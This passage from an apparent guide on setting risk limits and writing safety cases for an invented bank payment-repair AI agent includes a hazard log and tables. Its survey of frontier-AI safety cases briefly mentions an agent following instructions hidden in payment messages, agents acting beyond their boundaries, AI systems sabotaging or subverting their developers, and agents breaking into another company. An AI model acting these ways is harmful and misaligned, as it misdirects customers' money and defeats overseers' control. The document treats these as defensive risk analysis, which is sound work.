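| The agent pays the wrong one of a customer's existing payees | Two saved payees have similar names | The payer is up to £5,000 short and the right payee goes unpaid | If more than one saved payee fits, the payment stays on hold for a clerk | Head of payment operations |
| The agent releases a payment above £5,000 or edits a saved payee | Its login allows more than the approved boundary | Larger losses, and later payments that also go astray | The payment system enforces the limits, and staff compare the login with the boundary every month | Head of payment technology |
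| The agent follows an instruction hidden in a payment message | Outsiders can write text that the agent reads | A thief receives up to £5,000 a payment | The payment system rejects any correction that changes the payee's name | Head of fraud prevention |
| The agent makes the same wrong repair to every payment of one type | An outdated rule or old account data | Up to £380,000 a day goes astray at normal speed | Clerks check a daily sample of each type of repair and can suspend one type | Payments quality manager |
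| The agent releases a payment that the fraud agent wrongly cleared | Both agents run on the same model and miss the same signs | Customers lose money to thieves | Fixed rules outside both agents screen every payment again | Head of financial crime |
| The agent's repairs change without warning | The supplier alters the model or the way it runs | Errors appear in all types of payment at once | The agent repeats a set of known repairs each morning and starts work only if the results match | Supplier manager |

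## Set the limits of acceptable risk

The hazard log lists six ways the invented payment-repair agent could do harm, but not how much harm the bank would accept. Even with every control working, some payments will still reach the wrong J. Smith. The bank has to set a limit on these errors, and it should do so before anyone sees a test result.

### Why the limit comes first

If a firm tested an agent first and estimated that it would make 20 wrong payments a year, a manager who had already promised the savings would probably find a limit of 25 reasonable. A limit of 12 agreed before testing might have no better basis, but nobody would have chosen it so that the agent would pass.

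ISO 31000, the general risk management standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2018), recommends the same order. A firm should set its criteria at the start of a risk assessment and keep reviewing them afterwards. The bank may therefore change a limit later, but it needs a way to tell a good reason from an excuse. One test is whether the reason would still hold if the agent had passed. A new law on refunds would meet that test, unlike disappointment with the results. If the agent fails and the bank keeps the limit, the options in ISO 31000 include adding controls, doing more analysis, changing the objectives, and not starting the activity.

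Directors sometimes avoid stating risk criteria. A textbook chapter, *Risk assessment process*, attributes this to fear that a critic could later say the board was willing to accept a given amount of harm. A bank that approved a limit of 12 misdirected payments a year, for example, could face bad headlines. But the clerks who currently repair payments also misdirect some, and a board that sets no limit in practice accepts however many occur.

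*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) describes how a firm can turn a concern into a deployment decision. The firm decides which outcomes are unacceptable, translates them into conditions and thresholds, and repeatedly tests the agent against these with the model, prompt and tools fixed. It then deploys the agent, blocks it or changes its autonomy. If the invented bank follows this process, it can trace every threshold to a row in its hazard log. A threshold that doesn't correspond to a hazard was probably chosen because it was easy to measure.

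### What the law and standards already require

Article 9 of the EU's AI Act has the most explicit legal test for acceptable risk. It covers only high-risk systems, so it would not apply to the payment-repair agent, but a bank with a credit-scoring agent would have to meet it. According to the European Commission's *Article 9*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, the provider must reduce risk until the residual risk of each hazard, and of the system overall, "is judged to be acceptable". Before launch, the provider must also test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that it defined in advance. The Act therefore requires the provider to set limits before testing, but does not specify any numbers.

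The draft standard that will support Article 9, prEN 18228, does not specify acceptable levels of risk either. According to *AI Risk Management* (2026), a page by the German standards body DIN, providers must set their own objective criteria. DIN took public comments until 11 November 2026, so the text may still change. The draft is not meant for managing risks to the organisation itself, so a bank that copied its limits from its own operational-loss budget would be protecting the wrong party. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) adds that the standard must cover fundamental rights as well as health and safety.

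Lawyers disagree about whether a provider may weigh cost when it judges a risk acceptable. The Commission's 2021 draft of the Act required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible" through design. The final text changed this to "as far as technically feasible" and leaves open what is acceptable. Until a court or a standard settles this, a bank should not rest a high-risk system's case on cost alone. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns the article into a checklist that requires a provider to define acceptable residual risk, then give the figure for each hazard and for the whole system. The invented bank could usefully answer the same questions, though it has no legal duty to.

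ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who write safety standards, defines tolerable risk as the level that people accept in a given context "based on the current values of society". This definition is hard for a bank to apply, because its customers never agreed to the risk and most do not know that the agent exists. *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) separates social acceptance from ethical acceptability for a similar reason. A lack of complaints may only mean that customers have not noticed the risk, so the bank would still have to justify it to somebody who understood it.

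A firm's board can also rule out a use before anyone discusses limits. The Financial Stability Board suggested in its June draft that boards might prohibit some uses, such as fully automated decisions in critical business areas. Under such a ban, the hypothetical agent could propose repairs but not release payments.

### Four bases for a limit

Suppose that before the agent arrived, the bank's clerks repaired the same 120,000 payments a year, and that each clerk sent about 1 in 2,000 to the wrong account. A second clerk checked every repair and caught three quarters of these mistakes. Four common ways of choosing a limit would then give quite different answers:

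| Basis | Wrong payments allowed a year | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| An absolute limit | 12, if the bank chooses 1 in 10,000 | Somebody has to choose the number |
| No worse than the staff | 60 | Ignores the checks around the staff |
| No worse than the existing system | 15 | Keeps the faults of the existing system |
| Risk cut until further cuts cost grossly more than they save | No fixed number | Has no ceiling |

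**An absolute limit** applies whatever the alternatives are. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites American aviation, where failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. The Federal Aviation Administration sets that figure, so an airliner's manufacturer cannot relax it. No financial regulator appears to have set a figure for payments that an agent misdirects, so a bank has to choose its own. It could start from its risk-bearing capacity, the loss it could take without endangering its stability. But a bank that can survive losing £1 million would approve a very bad agent on that basis, so capacity is only an outer limit.

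**The staff comparison** seems fair, and the bank may already have the data. But here it would let the agent make four times as many mistakes as customers suffer now, because it leaves out the second clerk. The bank also has to measure its clerks' error rate before they move to other jobs, or it will have nothing to compare the agent with.

**The existing-system comparison** includes the second clerk. European transport regulators use a version of it called GAMAB, a French abbreviation, which requires a new system to be at least as good overall as the present one. Errors can build up if each new version of the agent only has to match the last one. If the tests cannot detect a 10% increase in errors, 12 wrong payments a year could become about 26 after eight versions. Ziosi and colleagues describe a similar "boiling frog" effect among AI developers, who compare new models with their own earlier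 models or with competitors'. The bank can avoid this by always comparing the agent with the clerks' process as it stood before launch.

**Gross disproportion** is the "reasonably practicable" test from British safety law. If adding a check would halve the agent's 12 wrong payments a year, it would save about £4,800 a year at £800 each. With a disproportion factor of 3, the bank should buy the check unless it costs more than three times that saving, or £14,400 a year. On its own, the test would let a bank run a very unreliable agent if its faults were expensive to fix.

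The bases work better together. The invented bank could adopt 12 as a fixed ceiling, check that choice against the existing system's 15, and keep looking for inexpensive ways to go lower. ISO/IEC recommends reviewing the tolerable level when new technology makes improvements affordable. With AI, that could happen every few months.

### When "no worse than a human" misleads

An average doesn't show whether errors are spread out or clustered. If twenty clerks together make 60 mistakes a year, those mistakes will fall on many different days. An agent that misreads one rule could make 60 in a single 75-minute run at its usual speed. The annual score would be the same, but the bank would have £48,000 to recover at once and 60 customers calling the same team.

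The effect is easy to underestimate. If *n* payments each have a probability *p* of going wrong, and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, the variance in the number of errors is:

np(1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

At 10,000 payments a month and an error rate of 1 in 2,000, the average is 5 errors a month. If the errors are uncorrelated, the standard deviation is about 2.2, so a month with more than 12 errors would be very unusual. If the correlation between errors is 0.01, the standard deviation rises to about 22. In the beta-binomial, a common statistical model of correlated errors, about four months in five would have no errors and the others would average about 24.

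This matters most when the bank runs a trial. The agent and the clerks are equally accurate on average, but the agent is far more likely to have a terrible month. A month-long trial would probably show no errors by the agent and five by the clerks, and the bank would wrongly conclude that the agent was much better than its staff.

Agents' errors can also be correlated across banks. The Financial Stability Board warns that firms relying on the same models and data may behave alike and amplify stress in a market. If several banks' agents misread the same new payment format on the same morning, many customers would go unpaid at once, even though each agent might still be "no worse than a human" over the year. The comparison with staff is still worth making, but the bank also needs a separate limit on how much can go wrong at once.

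### Why AI developers' thresholds are a poor model

Companies that build the most advanced AI models mostly use another kind of limit, called a capability threshold. This is a level of ability, such as being able to give substantial help with a serious cyber-attack, at which the developer promises to add safeguards or hold the model back. Ziosi and colleagues mainly criticise these thresholds for using ability as a stand-in for risk. A threshold shows that harm is possible but often leaves out who might attack and how well defended the targets are, which makes it hard to show that a safeguard is strong enough. They also consider thresholds badly suited to harms such as discrimination, which a test of ability does not reveal.

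Developers also apply their thresholds differently. Some halt a release when a model crosses a threshold, while others add stricter safeguards at each successive one. The EU's voluntary code for general-purpose AI is stricter. Companies that sign it must define risk tiers and acceptance criteria, and must keep a model off the market if its risk is not acceptable, according to *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026). Ziosi and colleagues note that the code also calls for a safety margin, which developers often leave out.

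*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 4% for how it set its risk tolerance. The company had promised to reduce risk to an "acceptable" level without defining the word. The reviewers accept that the science is still developing, but point out that the company will operate with some tolerance whether or not it writes one down. They want developers to publish the most risk they would accept, preferably as a probability and a severity.

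Developers have a harder problem than a bank because they sell one model for thousands of uses, and some of the harms they worry about have no upper bound. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) notes that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity would appear to be infinite, and multiplying it by a probability would give no useful answer. The invented agent has one job and its losses are capped, so the bank can state its limits in payments and pounds.

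Capability thresholds are still useful to the bank. If the supplier announces that a new model has crossed one for cyber-attacks, the bank should recheck any control that relied on the agent being unable to bypass its login. The safety margin is also worth copying. If an agent is estimated to make 11 wrong payments a year and the limit is 12, there is little room for error in the estimate.

### How often the agent may be wrong

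The invented bank's first criterion allows the agent at most 1 wrong release in 10,000. Over a year that is 12 wrong payments, worth about £9,600 at an average of £800 each. An agent that got 99.5% of payments right would make 600 wrong payments a year, 50 times the limit.

A "wrong release" is a payment that goes to the wrong account, in the wrong amount or twice. The bank counts the loss before recovery, because recovery depends on the recipient's honesty and the customer goes without the money in the meantime. The bank also caps the total value of wrong releases at £9,600 a year. Otherwise, the 12 permitted errors could all be payments at the £5,000 limit, which would cost £60,000.

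The bank also has to choose the period over which it counts errors. An agent that exactly met the limit would average one wrong release a month, but by chance alone it would make three or more in about one month in 12. A monthly limit of one would repeatedly fail an acceptable agent, so the bank judges the total over a rolling year. It still investigates any cluster, since three errors on one afternoon are more likely to share a cause. Working out how many tests it takes to show that an agent meets such a rate is a separate and difficult problem.

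An agent could meet this criterion by never releasing a payment, so the bank should also set a limit on the payments that the agent holds past their deadline.

### How much it may lose before someone stops it

*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a collection of agent metrics, gives a formula that treats risk as a single number:

Risk = probability of a violation × expected severity of a violation

The product is useful for ranking agents. It makes a poor limit, because 12 lost payments of £800 every year and one loss of £960,000 every hundred years both average £9,600 a year. The bank would barely notice the small losses, while the large one could lead to an investigation and cost senior managers their jobs. So the invented bank needs a second criterion for the worst case, and the worst case depends mostly on time:

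| Time until the agent stops | Loss at the hourly cap | Loss at normal speed |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | £25,000 | About £9,500 |
| 1 hour | £100,000 | About £38,000 |
| Ten-hour day | £1,000,000 | About £380,000 |

The table assumes that every payment is wrong and that none of the money comes back. Stopping a runaway agent in 15 minutes instead of at the end of the day cuts the loss by a factor of 40, which few improvements to the agent could match. The bank therefore sets a criterion that the agent must stop within 15 minutes of the start of a serious fault. This limit includes the time staff take to notice the fault. If they took 40 minutes to notice and another 15 to act, the loss could reach about £92,000.

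To keep the loss at £25,000, the bank needs a second cap of £25,000 in any 15-minute period. With only an hourly cap of £100,000, the agent could send 20 payments of £5,000 in the first minute and lose the whole £100,000 before anyone could react. The 15-minute period needs to be rolling, because if the count restarted at every quarter-hour, the agent could send £25,000 at 10:14 and the same again at 10:16.

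The normal-speed column shows a problem with one of the controls in the bank's hazard log. Clerks check a daily sample of each type of repair. If one type makes up a tenth of the payments and the agent gets all of them wrong, about £38,000 will have gone by the time the clerks check in the evening. Sampling at midday as well would cut that to about £19,000, which is within the £25,000 limit. A fault in every type of repair would reach the limit in about 40 minutes, so the bank needs an automatic check for that case.

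None of these figures covers the larger payments that the agent proposes, about 24 a day worth roughly £476,000 in total. If the approver clicks "yes" without reading, the hourly cap won't stop the payments. The bank should set a separate limit for them. Stopping time also differs from an impact tolerance, which limits how long customers can go without the service once the agent has stopped.

### What the agent must never be able to do

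Some outcomes are so serious that a bank should not set an acceptable rate for them. Paying a person under financial sanctions is the clearest example, because the UK authorities can fine a firm for a sanctions breach even if it did not know whom it was paying. At 120,000 payments a year, even a limit of one in a million would permit about one illegal payment every eight years, and the board would have approved it in advance.

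It is better to withhold an ability from an agent than to instruct the agent not to use it. ISO/IEC ranks protective measures similarly. A designer should first try to remove the hazard by changing the design, then add guards, and only then rely on instructions, because guards can fail and people may ignore instructions. A line in the agent's prompt telling it not to pay sanctioned people is an instruction, so it ranks last. The invented bank's payment system instead refuses to release any payment that sanctions screening has not cleared, and the agent has no login that could grant clearance.

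The bank can fairly claim that the agent cannot bypass sanctions screening, but not that no sanctioned person will ever receive money. The agent may pay only accounts that the customer has paid before, but a government could have added one of those payees to its sanctions list yesterday. The payment system must therefore screen each payment against the current list at the moment of release. Even then, screening can miss a payee who uses a false name.

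The list of never events should be short. For this agent it might also include changing its own limits and deleting its own logs, both of which the bank can prevent through permissions. "Never pay the wrong person" does not belong on the list, because the agent must be able to pay people to do its job. If the bank listed it, staff would soon get used to never events. After a real never event, the agent stops at once, however good its record has been.

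### Harms that money does not measure

An £800 loss is small for a company but could be a month's food money for a pensioner. ISO/IEC defines vulnerable consumers as people at greater risk because of factors such as age, literacy, or physical or mental condition. Article 9 requires providers of high-risk systems to consider whether the system is likely to harm children or other vulnerable groups. The hypothetical bank could separately count wrong or late payments that leave a customer unable to pay for rent, food or heating, and promise to put them right the same day.

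A good average error rate can hide unfair treatment. Suppose a tenth of the payments belong to customers whose names have several accepted English spellings, and these customers suffer 6 of the year's 12 errors. The agent meets its overall limit, but its error rate is 1 in 2,000 for these customers and 1 in 18,000 for everybody else. Many of them may belong to ethnic minorities, so the bank could be discriminating unlawfully without intending to.

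With so few errors, the bank would miss a smaller gap. If the agent treats everyone alike, this group should suffer one or two errors a year, but chance alone would produce three or more in about one year in nine. Payments the agent leaves on hold are a better measure because there are far more of them. The bank could set a maximum gap between groups in the share of payments left on hold. It could also test the agent before launch on invented payments that are identical except for the name.

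The bank should sort its legal duties before setting limits for them. Some are absolute, like the ban on paying sanctioned people, and belong with the never events. Others require reasonable care, so a single error need not be a breach, although a bank that knew about a pattern of errors and did nothing would probably be in breach. A limit is legitimate for these duties as long as it triggers a correction, but a board should never approve a criterion that permits a certain number of breaches.

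### Adding up risk across agents

If the invented bank ran 20 agents that each met these limits, everyday errors would add up to 240 wrong payments a year, worth £192,000. The risk from runaways also depends on whether the agents fail together. Suppose each agent has a 1 in 100 chance of a £25,000 runaway in a given year. If the causes are unrelated, the bank will probably see about one runaway every five years, and almost never several at once. If all 20 agents use one supplier's model and run away only when a bad update affects them all, the bank has a 1 in 100 chance each year of losing £500,000 in a morning. The average loss is £5,000 a year in both cases.

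The shared failure could cost more than £500,000, because the same few people would have to stop 20 agents within 15 minutes. ISO 31000 tells firms to decide in advance how to account for combinations and sequences of risks. For the bank, this means a total limit set by the board, a share of it for each agent, and a separate limit for each group of agents that depend on the same model. A new agent then has to fit within what remains of these limits, even if it looks harmless by itself.

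Risk managers can combine unlike risks with methods such as weighted sums, but Ziosi and colleagues find little research on whether these methods work for advanced AI. They also leave open whether one unacceptable risk should make a whole system unacceptable. For high-risk systems in the EU, it effectively does, because Article 9 requires the risk from each hazard to be acceptable as well as the total. The bank would do well to follow the same rule. The established "globally at least equivalent" approach allows a firm to accept a greater risk in one place if it has cut risk by at least as much elsewhere. That may suit risks that fall on the bank itself, but the tenant whose rent went astray doesn't benefit when someone else's payment goes through faster.

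### Who may grant an exception

Eventually, the head of payment operations will ask to raise the hourly cap to £150,000 for one day to clear a backlog. That would raise the worst possible loss for the day from £1 million to £1.5 million. Whoever makes the request should not be the only person to approve it. *Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes that an agent's business owner score its potential harm and that the Chief Risk Officer (the executive in charge of risk management) or a delegate countersign the score. This is only a proposal, but requiring two signatures would also suit exceptions to the cap.

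The invented bank could allow the Chief Risk Officer to approve a temporary breach of one agent's limits, as long as the bank stays within the total the board has set. Anything beyond that total goes to the board. The request should state the limit, the reason, the possible extra loss and an additional safeguard, such as a clerk who monitors outgoing payments. Nobody at the bank can grant an exception for a never event. A payment to a sanctioned person needs a government licence, and even then a human should make it.

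Staff who run the agent should be able to tighten a limit or stop the agent without approval. Loosening a limit should be slower and leave a record, and if the same exception keeps recurring, the bank should either change the limit formally or stop granting the exception. Each exception also needs an expiry time that the payment system enforces, because a temporary cap that someone must remember to remove may well become permanent.

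## Write the argument that the agent is safe enough

The invented bank has a boundary, a hazard log and a set of limits for its payment-repair agent. A director who received all three would still have to work out why together they justify letting software release £8 million a month. The written argument explains this by dividing one main claim into smaller ones that people can check.

### Two notations

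Safety engineers usually draw the argument as a tree, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. The two common notations are claims, arguments and evidence (CAE), which the London consultancy Adelard developed, and goal structuring notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s.

| Part of the case | CAE | GSN | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| What should be true | Claim | Goal | The agent never releases more than £5,000 without a person's approval |
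| Why the parts below are enough | Argument | Strategy | Every payment passes through one payment system, which checks the amount |
| What supports it | Evidence | Solution | A test in which staff tried to make the agent release £5,001 |
| Where it holds | Usually a side note | Context | Sterling payments between UK accounts |
| What the writer takes for granted | Usually a side note | Assumption | No other system can release a held payment |

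GSN has separate shapes for context and assumptions, so readers can quickly find what the bank has assumed. In the example, the assumption needs the most attention because the test at £5,001 proves very little if an old system can also release held payments.

CAE puts more weight on the reasoning between levels. *Building Blocks for Assurance Cases* (Bloomfield and Netkachova, 2014) describes a few standard steps a CAE writer can take, such as dividing a claim into parts or making a vague claim precise. The invented bank makes its claim precise when it replaces "reliably" with "at most 12 wrong payments a year".

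For a single agent, the choice of format hardly matters, and an indented outline is enough. A drawing tool becomes useful when a case has hundreds of claims and several of them share the same evidence.

### A tree for the payment-repair agent

The bank's tree could start like this:

```
C0  The agent is safe enough to repair payments within its boundary
    Boundary: releases up to £5,000 alone; proposes larger payments
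    Criteria: at most 12 wrong releases a year, worth at most £9,600;
              a serious fault stops within 15 minutes and costs
              at most £25,000; no never events
    |
    +-- C1  The bank has found the hazards that matter
    |       Evidence: hazard analysis, hazard log, past incidents
    |
    +-- C2  Systems outside the model enforce the limits
    |       Evidence: payment-system settings, attempts to break them
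    |
    +-- C3  The agent's errors are rare enough
    |       Evidence: tests on held payments, a supervised trial
    |
    +-- C4  The bank stops failures in time
    |       Evidence: timed drills, midday and evening samples
    |
    +-- C5  The bank keeps the case current
            Evidence: model version, morning test repairs, change log
```

The argument that joins the five sub-claims to C0 might read: "For each hazard in the log, a limit prevents it, or the agent's errors cause it rarely enough, or the bank stops it before the loss exceeds the criterion." C1 matters because the other claims cover only the hazards in the log. C5 matters because a test in March is weak evidence about an agent that changed in June.

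C2 needs a branch of its own for the 500 larger payments, because a system setting is no evidence that the approvals are real.

Most of the evidence in the tree does not exist yet. Drawing the tree now shows the bank which tests it has to run and which it can drop because they support no claim.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) sorts the claims in AI safety cases into three types. Some assert safety directly, some hold only under stated constraints, and some rest on what the system is able to do. The invented bank's main claim is the constrained type. The bank could not argue that the agent is unable to do harm, because the agent's job is to move money. The same paper separates arguments that link safety to a formal risk limit, as C3 does, from arguments that compare the system with an accepted one or rely on a recognised standard. A reader should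 challenge each differently. A comparison fails if the accepted system differed in a way that matters, while a risk argument can fail because the estimate is wrong.

### Defeaters

A defeater is a recorded reason why a claim might be false or why its evidence might not support it. Engineers borrowed the term from philosophy, where it means information that takes away a person's justification for a belief.

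A defeater can undermine a case in three ways. It can contradict the claim, for example when a clerk finds a £5,100 payment that the agent released alone. It can discredit the evidence, for example when the supplier turns out to have tuned the agent on the same payments the bank used to test it. Or it can show that sound evidence doesn't support the claim. Staff may have stopped the agent within 12 minutes in a drill, but if they knew the drill was coming, the result doesn't show that they would be as quick without warning.

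Suppose the bank writes this claim under C2: "The agent cannot send a customer's money to a thief, because the payment system releases money only to accounts that the customer has paid before." Its evidence is that the system blocked all 500 attempts by staff to pay new accounts.

A fraud investigator reads the claim and remembers a case. A thief sent a customer a fake invoice in her builder's name, with details of an account the thief had opened in that name. She replaced the builder's saved details with the thief's, paid the invoice, then reported the fraud and deleted the payee. Months later she pays her real builder and leaves out a digit. The agent searches her earlier payments for the builder's name and finds two accounts, one of them the thief's. She has paid both before, so the payment system would release the money to either. The bank's rule for a customer with two similar saved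 payees does not apply, because neither account is still saved.

All 500 test results are still correct, and the claim is false. The bank makes two changes to the payment system. It no longer counts an earlier payment if anyone has reported it as fraud or a mistake, and it leaves a payment on hold if the customer's history contains two accounts under one name. The claim becomes:

> The payment system releases a payment from the agent only if the same customer has paid that account before, nobody has reported the earlier payment as fraud or a mistake, and no other account in the customer's history has the same name.

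The new claim does not rule out paying a thief. If a customer has paid only the thief's account and has not yet noticed, they will have reported nothing, so the agent could still send the thief a second payment. The bank records this as a remaining risk and counts any such payment as a wrong release under C3. It also keeps the defeater in the case, with the date, the investigator's name and the answer, so that nobody later removes the new rule without knowing why it was added.

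Regulators have written some defeaters that a bank can copy. According to PYMNTS, the Financial Stability Board warns that highly autonomous agents may act outside their intended boundaries. This would defeat any limit that exists only in the agent's instructions. According to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), the OCC recognises that validating a system once may not be enough when updates, prompts or a third party can change its behaviour. That would defeat C3 if C5 were missing.

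### How much confidence the tree can carry

The main claim depends on all five sub-claims. If the bank is 95% confident in each one and the doubts are unrelated, the chance that all five are true is 0.95⁵, or about 77%.

The doubts may well be related, because one supplier update could falsify several claims at once. The bank can still work out a lower limit, whatever the relationship:

P(all true) ≥ 1 − [(1 − p₁) + (1 − p₂) + … + (1 − pₙ)]

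In words, the doubts at worst add up. Five doubts of 5% leave at least 75%. At best they overlap completely, and the total is as high as the weakest claim, 95%. Real cases have more than five claims. If each of the five rested on three others, the figures would be:

| Confidence in each claim | 5 claims, unrelated doubts | 5 claims, worst case | 15 claims, unrelated doubts | 15 claims, worst case |
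|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 50% | 21% | No guarantee |
| 95% | 77% | 75% | 46% | 25% |
| 99% | 95% | 95% | 86% | 85% |

These figures give the chance that every step of the argument holds, not the chance that the agent is safe. A contributor to a discussion among safety engineers, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* (2014), pointed out that a system often turns out to be acceptably safe even when the argument for it is full of holes. But a bank that launched an agent on the basis of such an argument would be relying on luck.

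A more serious weakness of the calculation is that the 95% is someone's judgment rather than a measurement. A careful writer who divides one claim into three may also lower the total, although nothing about the agent has changed. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists the failure to capture confidence and uncertainty among four published criticisms of safety cases. There is still no generally accepted method for capturing them. The bank would do better to use the arithmetic to find its weakest claims than to give the board a single percentage.

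The arithmetic also shows that a claim of very rare errors isn't enough on its own. Suppose the bank is 95% confident that at most 1 release in 10,000 goes wrong. The other 5% allows for any higher error rate, including an agent that gets every payment wrong. If the whole 5% is assigned to that worst case, the chance that a given payment goes wrong is 0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 1, or about 5%, which is 500 times the limit. More testing would reduce the doubt but never eliminate it.

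Enforced limits help here because they still hold when C3 is false. If the 5% doubt is treated as the chance of a runaway agent, the expected loss is £1,250 (5% of £25,000), provided that the cap on each 15-minute period and the stopping procedure both work. Without them, the agent could run at the hourly cap all day, and the expected loss would be £50,000 (5% of £1 million). The bank can therefore be more confident that no single fault will cost over £25,000 than that C0 is true in full. The first claim rests on C2 and C4. The bank should report the two claims separately.

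### Safety cases for advanced AI, 2024 to 2026

Companies that build the most capable AI models have been considering safety cases for a different reason, to show that a model will not cause a catastrophe. *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets out an early framework with four kinds of argument. A developer could argue that the system is totally unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures are strong enough to prevent one, that the system is trustworthy even though it could do harm, or, for much more powerful systems, that credible AI advisers judge it safe.

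Clymer and colleagues then rate sixteen example arguments on how practical each is now, how much confidence it could ever give, and whether it would still work for very powerful systems. Monitoring, reasoning that the model writes out in readable form, and testbeds score best, but no argument gets full marks on all three measures. A bank's position is easier, since its agent has one job and its payment system can refuse the agent's instructions.

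Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) then published a template for arguing that a model lacks dangerous cyber-attack skills. It starts with the ways an attacker might use the model, turns these into test tasks, and uses the results to support the main claim. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) addresses a harder problem, an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage the company's work. The company would train the system through debates in which AI systems point out flaws in each other's answers. The sketch rests on four claims: the system is good at debating, good debaters are mostly honest, the system stays honest in use, and the setting where it is used can tolerate some errors.

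The sketch explicitly depends on research that nobody has done yet. It would be a poor basis for approval, but it shows which results are missing, and a bank's first draft could do the same. The fourth claim also applies directly to the invented bank, because the bank has designed its limits so that it can tolerate some errors.

Researchers at York, where GSN began, think this work pays too much attention to the model. In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), Habli, Hawkins and colleagues say that a case should be balanced, integrated and grounded. A balanced case weighs safety alongside matters such as privacy and fairness. An integrated case joins the social, ethical and technical arguments so that people can trace one to another. A grounded case builds on established safety practice, including attention to context. *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, also from York, criticizes the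 sketches from AI researchers on this last point. The York approach suits a bank better because its claim covers the whole deployment.

OpenAI moved closer to using safety cases after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, calls for structured safety documentation before continuing any run of frontier reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Ideally the documents would be safety cases, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star", but it admits that these will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

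Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, describes how the process should work. Once the training team has written its case, a colleague from outside the team looks for flaws in it and writes a dissent report, which the team must answer. Senior reviewers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, can each veto the run. If anyone finds a new flaw that might invalidate the case, such as a security hole, OpenAI must start a plan to pause every affected run. The pause plan is the part most worth copying, because it gives a defeater an immediate practical effect.

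The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* notes that the guidelines cover only this stage of training, not a model's use inside or outside the company. By 18 November, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety cases as a process OpenAI had introduced, and a safety review as a condition for moving from research to internal use and then to release.

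Outsiders are starting to test some of the claims. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine whether training rewarded models for subverting their developers, whether models do so under demanding tests, whether they have tried it in internal use, and whether their reasoning would reveal it. These questions are effectively sub-claims of a safety case. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive promised in September.

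None of these documents is a safety case for a particular model, so a bank can use the procedure but has no finished example to copy.

### What a system card can and cannot support

A system card is a developer's description of a model's abilities, tests, safeguards and known limits. Ziosi and colleagues note that system cards are meant to set out intended uses, but that developers have adopted them unevenly. Some commitments are firmer, such as Anthropic's undertaking to publish, in system cards or risk reports, its assessments of how its Claude models tend to behave.

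The invented bank can use a card as evidence about the model, and has to supply the rest:

| Sub-claim | What the developer's documents may offer | What the bank must show |
|---|---|---|
| C1: hazards | Known weaknesses, such as following hidden instructions | What those weaknesses could do to a held payment |
| C2: limits | Safeguards in the developer's own service | The payment system enforces each limit |
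| C3: errors | Scores on general tests | The error rate on its own held payments |
| C4: stopping | How the developer monitors for misuse | Its own staff or systems stop the agent within 15 minutes |
| C5: currency | Version names and release notes | It notices changes, including unannounced ones, and retests |

Developers also write their safety documents with much larger harms in mind. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* covers catastrophic and systemic risks as American and European law define them. A model could pass every test in both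 documents and still send £40,000 of the bank's payments to the wrong accounts each month.

The tests also miss problems within their own scope. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that, when some OpenAI staff used it, failed in new ways that the tests before deployment had not caught. OpenAI withdrew access until it had written new tests and added monitoring. The bank should expect its own agent to fail in ways that earlier tests missed, so it should begin its own testing when the card shows no problems.

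There is also some reason to doubt how carefully AI companies prepare the cards. David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's model launches, resigned and wrote in October that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough", according to The Business Times' *'Time for trial and error is over'*. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. Robinson's complaint concerns the company's culture, and the article does not mention any false report. But he knew the reports well, and a bank would be unwise to rest a whole branch of its argument on one of them.

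### The Nimrod review and Leveson's objection

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Its manufacturer, BAE Systems, had finished a safety case for the aircraft about two years earlier. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, reported in 2009 that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because the type had flown for 30 years. They treated the case as paperwork to confirm this. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, and nobody properly assessed the fire hazard that probably destroyed the aircraft.

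MIT's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* cites the Nimrod as an example of a "paperwork culture", in which people write elaborate arguments for safety but do little to bring it about. It adds that Haddon-Cave's review named the use of safety cases as a major contributor to the loss. That is harsher than Haddon-Cave's own verdict. He condemned how the Nimrod safety case was written, but he wanted to keep the practice, make the documents shorter and call them "risk cases".

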